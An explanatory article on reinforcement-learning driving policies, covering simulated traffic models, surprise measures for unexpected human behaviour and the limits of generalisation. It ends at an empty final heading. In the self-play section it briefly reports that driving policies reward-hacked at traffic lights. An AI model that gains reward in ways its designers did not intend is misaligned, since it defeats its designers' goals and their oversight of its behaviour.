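# Reinforcement learning driving policies and unexpected human behaviour

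## What is a driving policy, and how does it learn about other road users?

A driving policy is the part of an automated car that decides what the car does next. It takes in a description of the road, the car's own motion and the people nearby, and outputs a decision, such as to brake, change lane or move into a gap in traffic. In much current research, the policy is a neural network that engineers train by reinforcement learning (RL), a method in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher rewards. An untrained policy drives more or less at random and crashes often, so most of this trial and error takes place in simulators. The other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulator are programs or recordings, and the policy's training there can only teach it about human behaviour through them. Real people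 sometimes do things that none of those programs or recordings did.

Engineers use the term "ego vehicle" for the car whose policy they are training or testing. The policy sits between perception and control in the car's software. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) describe sensing as building a model of the surroundings, which includes the position of every moving and stationary object, the location of kerbs and barriers, and what the signs and lights show. The driving policy uses that model to decide how to overtake, give way, merge or push ahead. Controllers then turn the decision into steering, throttle and brake. Policies differ in how much they leave to the controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes some policies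 that only pick a manoeuvre, others that output a trajectory, and others that set the steering angle and acceleration directly. Perception and policy can fail separately, so a car can locate a pedestrian to within a centimetre and still be wrong about what she will do next.

### A lane merge as a decision problem

RL needs the driving task in a particular mathematical form, and a single merge can illustrate all of it. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) puts the ego vehicle on a ramp beside a main lane where cars crawl at about 5 metres per second, some of them less than 2 metres apart. The ego vehicle does not have priority, so when no gap is large enough, it can merge only if a car in the main lane slows down to make room.

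The *state* is everything that bears on what can happen next. Here it holds each car's distance to the merge point, its speed and its acceleration, plus a "cooperation level" between 0 and 1 for every driver on the main lane, which sets how willing that driver is to yield. The *action* is what the ego vehicle does at each time step. It can raise or lower its acceleration by 0.5 or 1 m/s², leave it alone, brake hard at 4 m/s², or release the brake. The *reward* is +1 for getting 50 metres past the merge point and −1 for a collision. The *transition function*, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the ego vehicle takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest average *discounted return*,

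$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. Discounting shrinks rewards that arrive late. A merge that takes 20 steps is worth about 0.36 and one that takes 40 steps about 0.13, so the policy has a reason to hurry even though the reward contains no term for time.

The ego vehicle cannot see the whole state. It measures the position and speed of up to four nearby cars, but no sensor measures their drivers' cooperation levels. This is called *partial observability*, and the decision problem as a whole is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. A *driver type* is a hidden property that shapes what another road user does, such as cooperation level. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with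 Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets up a merge with two types that can look identical in a single snapshot: cooperative drivers, who try to open a gap, and distracted drivers, who do not react to the ego vehicle.

Bouton and colleagues trained their policy with deep Q-learning. A small network estimates the return that would follow each of the seven actions. After each step, the algorithm compares the estimate for the action taken with a better-informed one, the reward just received plus 0.95 times the highest estimate for the new situation. It then adjusts the network's weights to narrow the difference. Training for three million steps took about 40 minutes. When the researchers trained in dense traffic from the start, the policy learned to stand still on the ramp, which avoids every collision but never completes a merge. They got a policy that merges by starting with sparser traffic, 5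 to 12 cars on the main lane, and raising the density later, without changing the reward.

The main alternative to RL is imitation learning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest version, behaviour cloning, in which engineers collect pairs of situations and human actions and train a network to reproduce the actions with the smallest average error. The method needs no reward and no simulated traffic, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that small errors accumulate and can carry the car into situations for which it has no example to copy. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows this with one network trained in two ways and started near the edge of the road. The version trained by imitation steered too little and drifted off, while the version trained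 by RL slowed down and turned back into its lane. This is a single picture and gives no failure rate, but a plausible explanation is that expert drivers seldom get into such positions, whereas a policy that learns from its own mistakes often does. RL in simulated traffic, however, loses the real human behaviour in recorded data. Offline RL keeps it by learning from a fixed store of recorded driving, but cannot try anything that the store lacks.

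### Where the other drivers come from

Other people have no place of their own in this formalism. They are part of the transition function. If each road user chooses independently at each instant, that function splits into factors:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = P_{\text{ego}}(s'_{\text{ego}} \mid s_{\text{ego}}, a)\;\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(s'_i \mid s).$$

The first factor is the physics of the ego vehicle. The remaining factors, one for each other road user, make up the *traffic model*, which is whatever controls those road users in the simulator. According to Li and colleagues, most studies of RL for motion planning make the ego vehicle the only learner and treat the other road users as part of the environment.

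Because training maximises average reward, a human habit influences the policy only as far as the traffic model produces it. If a habit never appears, the policy is never rewarded for coping with it. Rare events are also hard to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that if an accident occurs with probability $p$, and ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1, the penalty for the accident must be much larger than $1/p$ to affect learning. For a one-in-a-million accident, the penalty must be well above a million, which makes the learning signal so noisy that training may go badly wrong. They also doubted that people fit the Markov assumption. A driver who was cut off a minute ago may refuse to yield now, and a list of current positions and speeds doesn't include the reason.

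Rahmani and colleagues report that popular simulators typically control other vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. Newer training set-ups also use self-play and models learned from recorded driving.

The standard rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised to reproduce congestion on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration from the car's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speed at which that gap is closing:

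$$\dot v = a\,(1 - F - B), \quad F = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \quad B = (s^*/s)^{2}, \quad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $s$ is a distance and $a$ is the car's maximum acceleration, not the state and action of the merge. The free-road term $F$ compares the speed $v$ with $v_0$, the speed the driver would like on an empty road, and reduces the acceleration to zero as the two converge. The exponent $\delta$, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, determines how late the acceleration eases off. The braking term $B$ compares the gap the driver wants, $s^*$, with the actual bumper-to-bumper gap $s$, and makes the car brake when the actual gap is too small. The wanted gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a safe time headway $T$, and a term that grows with the closing speed $\Delta v$ and depends on a comfortable braking rate $b$. With the original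 values ($T$ = 1.6 s, $a$ = 0.73 m/s², $b$ = 1.67 m/s²), a driver at 20 m/s wants 32 metres on top of the standstill distance, and another 45 if closing at 5 m/s. In an emergency the model brakes harder than necessary, which makes it collision-free.

Treiber and colleagues modelled only a single lane. Driving simulators add steering by keeping each IDM car on the centreline of its lane (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*). The car reacts to the ego vehicle only when that vehicle is directly ahead of it. Unless the simulator adds further rules, the IDM car does not change lane, cut in or swerve. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared IDM traffic with recorded traffic in the same difficult scenes. No IDM car left the drivable area, against 4.36 per cent of recorded cars, and the IDM cars' paths were less varied. But the IDM cars were involved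 in more collisions with the ego vehicle (2.33 per cent against 1.53), which Peng and colleagues attribute to the model reacting only to the vehicle ahead.

Bouton and colleagues had to extend the formula so that drivers on the main lane could yield. Each driver estimates how long it and the merging car will take to reach the merge point. If the merging car's time is shorter than the driver's own time multiplied by the cooperation level, the driver treats the merging car as the vehicle ahead. At a level of 0.5, a driver 4 seconds away makes room only for a car that will arrive in less than 2 seconds. At 0, the driver ignores the merging car until it crosses the merge point. Bouton and colleagues conceded that this might not represent human drivers precisely, but they wanted a broad range of behaviour.

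In *log replay*, each simulated road user repeats the path that a real one took, including any lane drift or broken rule, typically in clips of about nine seconds. These road users don't react to the ego vehicle, so if it brakes where the recorded car did not, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and drives into it. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording in a feasible way that the others could reasonably accommodate. Under replay, the ego vehicle collided with at least one of them in 83.46 per cent of the scenes. Zhang and colleagues picked the scenes for conflict, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary driving. The problem matters for RL because a policy that learns by trial and error constantly departs from the recording, and from replay it learns that other people never give way.

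Some set-ups combine the two methods. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its policy among both replayed and IDM-controlled vehicles. In the simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues use, cyclists and pedestrians follow their recordings even when the surrounding cars react. A policy can therefore practise negotiating with drivers there, but not with cyclists or pedestrians.

Models trained on recorded driving are meant to produce traffic that both behaves like human drivers and reacts to other road users. One widely used example, SMART, splits movement into half-second pieces and predicts the next piece for every road user in the scene, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses a retrained version of SMART as a more human-like alternative to IDM. Such traffic isn't confined to the centreline and can in principle reproduce anything in its recordings, including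 lane changes and illegal manoeuvres. The learned traffic of Peng and colleagues, which uses a different kind of network, came very close to matching the variety of the recordings.

These models also make mistakes that their human examples did not. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two best entries in a 2024 competition for simulated road users collided in 5 to 6 per cent of scenarios and left the road in 6 to 12 per cent, while the recorded people rarely or never did either. A policy trained among such models meets odd behaviour, but some of it comes from flaws in the simulator. How well the models react to other road users is also uncertain. The competition let each model control the ego vehicle as well as all the other road users, and scored how closely the result matched the recording. Zhang and colleagues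 object that a model can score well this way without ever responding to a car it does not control.

*Self-play* uses no human examples of behaviour. Copies of the policy in training also control the other road users, up to 64 of them per scene in the work of Cornelisse and colleagues. Recordings supply only the scene and each car's start and destination. Every copy receives 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and it learns the rest of its behaviour in training. The cars react to the ego vehicle and to one another, and only physics and the reward keep them in lane. They learn to obey a traffic rule only where doing so increases their reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) traced some of their policies' failures to a missing incentive to stop at stop signs and to reward hacking (collecting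 reward in a way the designers did not intend) at traffic lights. Unless the designers give the copies different reward weights, the policy also trains only with cars that make decisions exactly as it does, and Distelzweig and colleagues found that policies trained in pure self-play overfit to such partners.

### Hidden contexts and the generalisation gap

Researchers use the contextual Markov decision process to define precisely what it means for a policy to meet traffic it has not trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a process in which the environment draws a context $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context can change the starting state, the reward, what the policy observes and the transition function, which becomes $P(s'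 \mid s, a, c)$. The policy may or may not be able to observe the context. In the merge, the simulator gives every driver a cooperation level, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a desired speed of 4, 5 or 6 m/s before each episode. This mix of driver types is the context, and the policy cannot observe the cooperation levels in it.

Generalisation is then performance in contexts that training did not draw. In the zero-shot case, which the survey covers, the policy gets no further training in the new contexts, though it may use what it has seen so far in the episode. If $R(\pi, C)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ over a set of contexts $C$, the *generalisation gap* is

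$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

One could train the merging policy among drivers with cooperation levels above 0.5 and test it among drivers with levels below 0.5. The road, vehicles and reward would stay the same, so the gap in performance between training and testing would measure how much the change in drivers hurts the policy.

A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. The policy that stands still on the ramp gets no reward in any traffic, so its gap is zero. The gap can also be small because the test traffic happens to be easier than the training traffic. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside performance in the test contexts.

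How hard a test is depends on how the new contexts relate to the old ones. A new mix of drivers from the same distribution is a mild test. A driver who speeds up to close the gap is a harder one, because no cooperation level between 0 and 1 describes him; the least helpful driver in that simulator merely ignores the ego vehicle. The context also cannot change within an episode, so to represent a driver who looks up from her phone halfway through the merge, the designers would have to include her attention in the state. The formalism can represent both drivers, but only if somebody has thought of them. Even then, the policy may not generalise. Kirk and colleagues point out that in some problems, generalising to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of those contexts. Their driving example includes location, weather, lighting, road surface and destination in the context,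 but not other road users. They write that other agents could mathematically count as part of the dynamics, but that the methods for dealing with them tend to be quite different, and the survey does not cover that work.

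## What makes human behaviour unexpected, and can it be measured?

Whether behaviour is unexpected depends on whose expectations it is compared with. For example, the traffic in which Bouton and colleagues trained their merging policy had no drivers who speed up to close a gap, but such drivers are familiar to anyone who commutes by car.

### Unexpected to whom?

Behaviour is *unexpected to the policy* if the policy's training traffic gave it little or no probability in that situation. Almost every simulated car brakes at some point, but perhaps never on an empty motorway, in which case braking there would be unexpected. The definition uses the training traffic because a policy need not predict what other drivers will do. Bouton and colleagues' network, for example, never outputs the probability that another driver will yield.

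Behaviour is *unexpected to an attentive driver* if a competent person watching the road would not have anticipated it. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, simulated such a person with a model that relies heavily on traffic norms. The model samples possible trajectories for another car. If it sampled them using physics alone, a car in the next lane would veer across in many of them, and the simulated driver would keep dodging harmless traffic. The model therefore gives less weight to trajectories that break norms such as keeping to one's lane. Once a car has broken a norm, the model stops reducing the weight of trajectories that continue the violation, and the simulated driver prepares for them.

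The researchers tuned the model by hand on two conflicts, one with a car braking ahead and one with an oncoming car crossing the centreline. With the same settings, it also reproduced how people in a driving simulator reacted to a car that pulled out without yielding. But they specified the relevant norm separately for each scenario, so the result doesn't show that the model captures what drivers expect in general. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that co-developed the model, calls it the Reference Driver and uses it as a benchmark for a "careful and competent" human.

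A law or technical standard may apply another test, whether the behaviour was *reasonably foreseeable*. A car's designers must plan for behaviour that meets this test, and are not held responsible for behaviour that is too remote. The test is a judgement about responsibility, and how often the behaviour happens is only one consideration.

These measures can give different results. Suppose a driver with right of way stops and waves the ego vehicle through. An attentive person would understand at once, and a regulator would probably consider the gesture foreseeable. But a policy trained on log replay, where nobody ever gives way to it, has never encountered a car that stops for it, or a wave. A careful driver can foresee that a child may run out from behind a parked van, but not at which van or when. Some behaviour that would astonish a person is familiar to a policy. For example, cars in learned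 traffic models leave the road far more often than real ones, so a policy trained among them gets plenty of practice with this.

### Where unexpected behaviour comes from

Sorting unexpected behaviour by cause is useful because the cause affects what warning was possible. The categories overlap; for example, a drunk driver usually breaks rules too.

Some behaviour is rare but lawful, such as making a three-point turn on a busy street or stopping in the road to let a family of ducks cross. Traffic rules don't help predict this behaviour because it breaks none of them. Each case is rare, but there are many, and adding one to a simulator does not prepare a driving policy for the others. In the chapter *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ford engineers Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues (2022) call this the long tail of human driver behaviour and count it among the reasons that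 choosing the best decision on the road remains an open problem.

Rule-breaking is often not surprising. Drivers speed and roll through stop signs so regularly that other people allow for it. Violations are dangerous when others don't allow for them, because traffic depends on people trusting the rules. For example, a driver with a green light doesn't slow down for every car waiting at a red light.

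Impaired or erratic road users are hard to predict for a different reason. Where people seem to be going usually suggests what they will do, but a driver who is falling asleep may drift across the line without meaning to. Earlier behaviour often gives some warning. A car that has been weaving for half a minute is likely to keep weaving, though a policy can use this only if its input includes past observations.

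Other behaviour is ordinary but hidden until late, as when the child behind the van crosses the road. Knowing more about how children behave would not reveal her any sooner, so the remedy is mostly to drive more slowly. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres in each second before it starts to brake, compared with about 8 metres at 30 km/h.

Finally, the automated car can itself provoke the behaviour, for instance when someone steps into the road to find out whether it will stop.

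### People who exploit a cautious car

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse how pedestrians deal with automated cars. Crossing in front of traffic resembles the game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first and both do badly if neither gives way. In Millard-Ball's model, as described in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian yields to a conventionally driven car but walks out in front of a self-driving one and wins. The pedestrian knows that no drunk or distracted driver is in control and that the car will follow the law.

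A simple inequality, which is not taken from Millard-Ball's article, shows how this works. Suppose crossing at once is worth $b$ to the pedestrian, a collision costs $h$, and the car fails to stop with probability $p$. Crossing is the better choice if

$$p\,h < (1-p)\,b.$$

Suppose the harm $h$ is 10,000 times the benefit $b$. If one human driver in a thousand fails to stop, the expected harm is about ten times the benefit, so the pedestrian should wait. If only one automated car in a million fails to stop, the expected harm is a hundredth of the benefit, so the pedestrian should go.

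The argument depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that they may not be able to while automated and human-driven cars share the road. With the invented numbers above, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart should keep waiting until about nine cars in ten are automated. But a robotaxi with a company logo and a roof sensor is easy to recognise.

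Millard-Ball's model implies that pedestrians could act with impunity. According to UC Santa Cruz, he thinks this might help cities shift towards walking, but that the delays might also put people off automated cars. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a guest post about the article, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

Laboratory evidence gives the game-theoretic account some support. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) reviews the Sequential Chicken model, in which a car and a pedestrian approach the same spot and each repeatedly chooses to slow down or carry on. Researchers fitted one parameter of the model to experiments in which they asked pedestrians to play the game. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) then put people in front of a physical automated vehicle under controlled conditions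 and concluded that Sequential Chicken can explain their behaviour. These experiments do not measure how often people on real streets take advantage of such a vehicle, and participants in an experiment have good reason to believe that nobody will let the vehicle hit them.

*Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) models a similar choice for a cyclist at a junction, who can yield, walk or keep cycling as a vehicle approaches. The vehicle may be automated or have a human driver. The automated vehicle is as risk-averse as its programmers can make it, while human drivers are often distracted, so the cyclist's best choice can depend on how many vehicles are automated. If real cyclists reason this way, recordings made while automated cars are scarce will predict cyclists' behaviour less well as those cars become more common.

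Making the policy more cautious is not enough to solve this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that a driving policy must cope with unexpected behaviour without being so defensive that it disrupts normal traffic. If the reward penalises collisions heavily and delay hardly at all, the policy may learn to stop for anyone who steps forward, and people who notice have a reason to step forward more often.

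### Putting a number on surprise

The simplest measure of surprise comes from information theory. If a predictor gives an event $x$ the probability $P(x)$, the event's *surprisal* is

$$S(x) = -\log P(x).$$

Suppose the ego vehicle has right of way at a junction, and a predictor gives a probability of 0.98 that the other car will yield and 0.02 that it will not. If the car yields, the surprisal is $-\ln 0.98 = 0.02$. If it doesn't, the surprisal is $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$, nearly 200 times as much. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.)

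*Bayesian surprise* measures how much an observation changes a belief. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the belief after seeing the evidence $y$ and the belief before it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{m} P(m \mid y)\,\log\frac{P(m \mid y)}{P(m)},$$

where $m$ runs over the possibilities, here yielding and not yielding. Once the other car has driven into the junction, the probability of not yielding has gone from 0.02 to 1, and the Bayesian surprise is 3.91, the same as the surprisal.

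Surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ while the evidence is still incomplete. Suppose the other car is 30 metres from the line and has not slowed. This is true of every driver who won't yield, but also of one in ten of those who will, because they brake late. The observation is fairly unusual, with a probability of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118 and a surprisal of 2.14. But late braking is still the more likely explanation. The probability of not yielding rises only from 0.02 to 0.17, so the Bayesian surprise is just 0.22.

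In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) applied surprisal and Bayesian surprise to real traffic. They used a neural network trained on observed traffic to predict a probability distribution over where a road user will be at each moment in the next few seconds. For surprisal, they compared a car's actual position with the prediction made one second earlier. For Bayesian surprise, they compared two predictions about the same future moment, one made two seconds before the other.

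Both measures proved awkward. Position is continuous, so to calculate surprisal one has to divide the road into bins. Narrower bins contain less probability, and the score for the same movement rises without limit as they shrink. Surprisal is also above zero even when the likeliest thing happens. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues proposed *Residual Information*, which compares the outcome with the most probable one:

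$$h_r(x) = \log\frac{\max_{x'}P(x')}{P(x)}.$$

At the junction, this gives 0 if the other car yields and $\ln 49 = 3.89$ if it doesn't. With continuous positions, the dependence on bin width disappears as the bins shrink.

Bayesian surprise has a different fault. It registers any gain in information, even when nobody would find it surprising. For example, if a car on a motorway has its indicator on, the driver may be about to change lane or may have forgotten to turn it off. Finding out which is true changes an observer's belief, but neither answer would be unexpected. The researchers' second measure, *Antithesis*, counts only outcomes that were less expected than average beforehand and have since become more likely.

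The researchers, who all worked at Waymo, demonstrated all four measures on two events recorded by the company's vehicles, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis peaked in both events and, as intended, was zero more often than Bayesian surprise. Measures that compare predictions can also respond earlier than those that compare positions, because hard braking changes a car's predicted position before it has much effect on its actual position. But the researchers chose these events for being surprising, and the demonstration gives no rate of misses or false alarms.

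A high surprise score also does not mean danger. A car that stops for no reason on a parallel road is surprising but irrelevant. A cyclist may also deliberately cut close behind a moving car without surprising anyone. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest that a traffic conflict should require both closeness and surprise, which would exclude many of the harmless near passes counted when distance is the only criterion.

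### Surprise and reaction time

If surprise scores describe something real about drivers, they should help explain when drivers react. Accident analysts have often used fixed reaction times, such as 1.25 seconds for brake lights, but it is not obvious when to start measuring. A driver who sees the car ahead brake for a red light may already be slowing down and have nothing to react to. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe an approach that measures from the first surprising evidence of a conflict and treats the response as the result of more such evidence accumulating.

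Waymo built its earlier benchmark, NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), on this idea. Its developers fitted the response-time formula to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 Americans. They kept only events in which the driver was looking ahead and showed no sign of impairment. Annotators marked when the first surprising sign appeared and when the closing gap had become unmistakable. With $u$ for the seconds between those two moments, the fitted response time was

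$$t = 0.63 + 0.47\,u.$$

The formula predicts a response after 0.63 seconds if a hazard is obvious at once, and after 1.57 seconds if it takes two seconds to become obvious. The developers tested the formula on four simulator experiments, whose average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. It accounted for 62 per cent of the variation, but predicted only 2.36 seconds for the slowest. Four averages are too few for a strong test, and the annotators had to use their own judgement to decide which brake lights were surprising.

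Other conflicts may not follow the same pattern. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), which draws on simulator and naturalistic data, describes drivers who notice an oncoming car in their lane and then wait before acting. How long they wait depends on the time left, their uncertainty and the room to escape. Waiting can be sensible because the other car may return to its own lane, and a driver who has already swerved into that lane could meet it there.

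### A score is only as good as its predictor

All these measures depend on the choice of predictor, which supplies the probabilities. For the car that fails to yield at the junction, a predictor trained in a city where drivers often push in might give not yielding a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.02, which would lower the surprisal from 3.91 to 1.20 for the same manoeuvre. A predictor that assumes plain IDM traffic gives any departure from the centreline a probability of zero, so the surprisal is infinite whether a car drifts slightly or swerves head-on into the ego vehicle.

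*Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (2012) describes a traffic-forecasting service that alerted people to surprising jams. The service's designers built a separate model of what a typical user would expect at each bottleneck and scored the current state of the road against it, rather than looking for statistical anomalies as such.

Driving researchers also have to choose what traffic to train the predictor on. To measure how unexpected a behaviour is given a policy's training, they would need a predictor trained on the same traffic as the policy. A predictor trained on public roads, like Waymo's, measures how unusual a behaviour is on those roads. This is closer to an attentive driver's view but not identical to it, because people also rely on norms and cannot judge distant speeds precisely. No predictor can determine what a designer should have foreseen. A high surprise score may mean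 either that a person did something odd or that the predictor was poor, which makes it harder to use surprise as an alarm in a moving car.

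## Why is unexpected behaviour a different problem from new roads or bad weather?

A driving policy can fail in fog, on a road layout missing from its simulator, or near a driver who behaves in a way that no one did in training. Machine-learning researchers call all three *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it later receives. The argument for treating unexpected behaviour separately is that it affects a different part of the decision problem, which better cameras and more varied scenery do little to address.

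### Seeing correctly and choosing wrongly

Fog mainly changes the *observation function*, $O(o \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each sensor reading $o$ when the true state is $s$. A pedestrian in fog stands roughly where she would have stood on a clear day, but the camera's image of her is worse, and better sensors or more foggy training images address that directly. A new kind of behaviour changes the *transition function*, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the car takes action $a$ in state $s$. The sensors may measure another car's position and speed perfectly, and the policy may still choose wrongly because its action no longer has the same likely results.

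These problems overlap. Rain lengthens stopping distances, which are part of the transition function, and also changes how people drive. A new junction can change who gives way to whom. Engineers can measure the grip of a wet road on a test track and put the result in a simulator, but they have no equivalent measurement for what other road users will do.

A merge with invented payoffs shows how little has to change. The ego vehicle can merge in front of another car or wait. Merging pays +1 if the other driver yields and −50 if she does not, and waiting pays 0. If she yields with probability $p$, merging is worth

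$$V(p) = p - 50(1-p) = 51p - 50,$$

which is better than waiting only if $p$ exceeds 50/51, or about 0.980. Suppose that 99 drivers in 100 yield in the training traffic. Merging is then worth 0.49, and a well-trained policy merges. If only 95 in 100 yield on the road, the same merge is worth −1.55 and the policy should wait. The positions, speeds and sensor readings at the moment of decision can be identical in both cases.

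The result depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a failed merge were 5 instead of 50, merging would be right whenever more than five drivers in six yielded, and the drop from 99 to 95 would not affect the decision. But driving policies need heavy penalties for collisions, and with a heavy penalty, merging is right only if nearly all drivers yield. A small change in how often they yield can then change which action is better.

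The example also shows how much reward a policy loses when it cannot detect drivers' intent. On the road, a policy that cannot tell the drivers apart does best by always waiting, which earns 0. If it could tell them apart, it would merge in front of the 95 who yield, wait for the other five, and earn 0.95 on average. A sharper image of the other car would help the first policy only if it showed something about what the driver meant to do.

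### People react, and they share conventions

Other drivers respond to what the car does, whereas fog does not. If the car edges forward, some drivers brake and others close the gap. If it hangs back, more of them cut in. A driving policy therefore partly creates the situations it meets, so traffic recorded around one policy is an imperfect guide to the traffic another will face.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrated this with a double merge, in which cars join a short stretch of road from both sides and many have to cross to the other side before it ends. What each driver should do depends on what the others do, and the others are trying to make the same decision.

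When people have to coordinate, more than one arrangement often works. For example, everyone can drive on the left or everyone can drive on the right. Less formal conventions govern who goes first at a narrow bridge and how small a gap a driver may pull into. Game theorists call an arrangement an *equilibrium* if nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it.

Training can lead a policy to settle on driving conventions that people don't use. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a reward for reaching a destination safely does not rule out getting there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They call the conventions that can emerge from self-play "alien". More self-play is unlikely to correct such conventions, because they work among copies of the same policy.

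### How much can a small change in behaviour cost?

One might hope that if real drivers behave almost like the simulated ones, the policy will do almost as well among them. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result that goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, makes this precise. Take two decision problems with the same rewards but different transition functions, $P$ and $Q$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event at the next step, in any situation and after any action. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward for one step. Then for every policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$,

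$$\left|V_P^{\pi}(s) - V_Q^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\delta\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted return and $\gamma$ the discount factor. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is there because a single unexpected event can alter all later rewards. The other is there because such an event can happen at any step.

For the merge as a single decision, $\gamma$ is 0, $\delta$ is 0.04 and $\Delta$ is 51, so the bound is 2.04, exactly the fall from 0.49 to −1.55. When the merge takes many steps, the bound rises to 816 with the discount factor of 0.95 that Bouton and colleagues used. That bound is uninformative, because a merge that ends in either +1 or −50 cannot lose more than 51. For the lemma to guarantee a loss smaller than 0.49, the simulated and real probabilities would have to agree to within about 1 in 40,000 in every situation.

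A tighter argument relies on the payoff coming only once. If simulated and real traffic can differ by 4 per cent at each of 40 steps, the chance that they match at every step may be as low as $0.96^{40}$, or about 0.20. In the other 80 per cent of cases the payoffs could differ by up to 51, so the possible loss is still about 41.

Because $\delta$ is a maximum, a single situation in which real people do something that simulated drivers never do can make it large, even if the policy seldom gets into that situation. Researchers also cannot measure the difference between real and simulated behaviour when the real behaviour has never been recorded. A large $\delta$ makes the bound loose, but it does not show that policies fail, because the actual loss may still be small. Only experiments with driving policies can show how large the loss is.

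### Why rare behaviour teaches so little

Training on more traffic is a slow way to teach a policy about unexpected behaviour, because most traffic contains little of it. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) analyses why this rarity slows learning. A neural network learns by following a gradient, the direction in which to change its weights so that average performance improves. The training algorithm estimates this direction from a batch of samples. The paper divides the samples into normal and safety-critical ones, and assumes that the normal ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Individual normal samples still add noise to the estimate.

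Let $\rho$ be the fraction of samples that are safety-critical. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that counts every normal sample as zero. If the size of a sample's contribution does not depend on which kind it is, the variances satisfy

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{all samples}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{critical samples only}).$$

If one sample in a million is critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance, and averaging out the extra noise takes a million times as many samples. The assumption about the size of contributions is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's weights are close to random. Later, a different problem appears because the policy encounters fewer dangerous situations as it improves, and so can learn less from them.

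Rare accidents need a heavy penalty, which makes this worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the return is then roughly $pr^2$ or more, where $p$ is the probability of an accident and $r$ is the penalty. For a one-in-a-million accident with a penalty of ten million, the average penalty is 10 per episode, but the standard deviation is about 10,000. On average, a million episodes pass before the first accident.

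Training only on dangerous samples would help, but somebody has to identify them. In an earlier version of the article, Liu and Feng (2022) noted that a collection of crashes would probably not be enough. The policy also needs near misses, because it has to learn what works as well as what fails.

Rarity is not peculiar to behaviour. Black ice is rare too, and Liu and Feng treat weather, roads and the conduct of road users as parts of one large space of variables. Rare behaviour is harder to manufacture, though. An engineer who needs more fog can add it to ordinary scenes and leave the traffic as it was. An engineer who needs more drivers who refuse to yield must also decide what such a driver does when the ego vehicle brakes, hesitates or merges anyway. (Rarity also makes safety hard to prove on public roads, which is a separate problem.)

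### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

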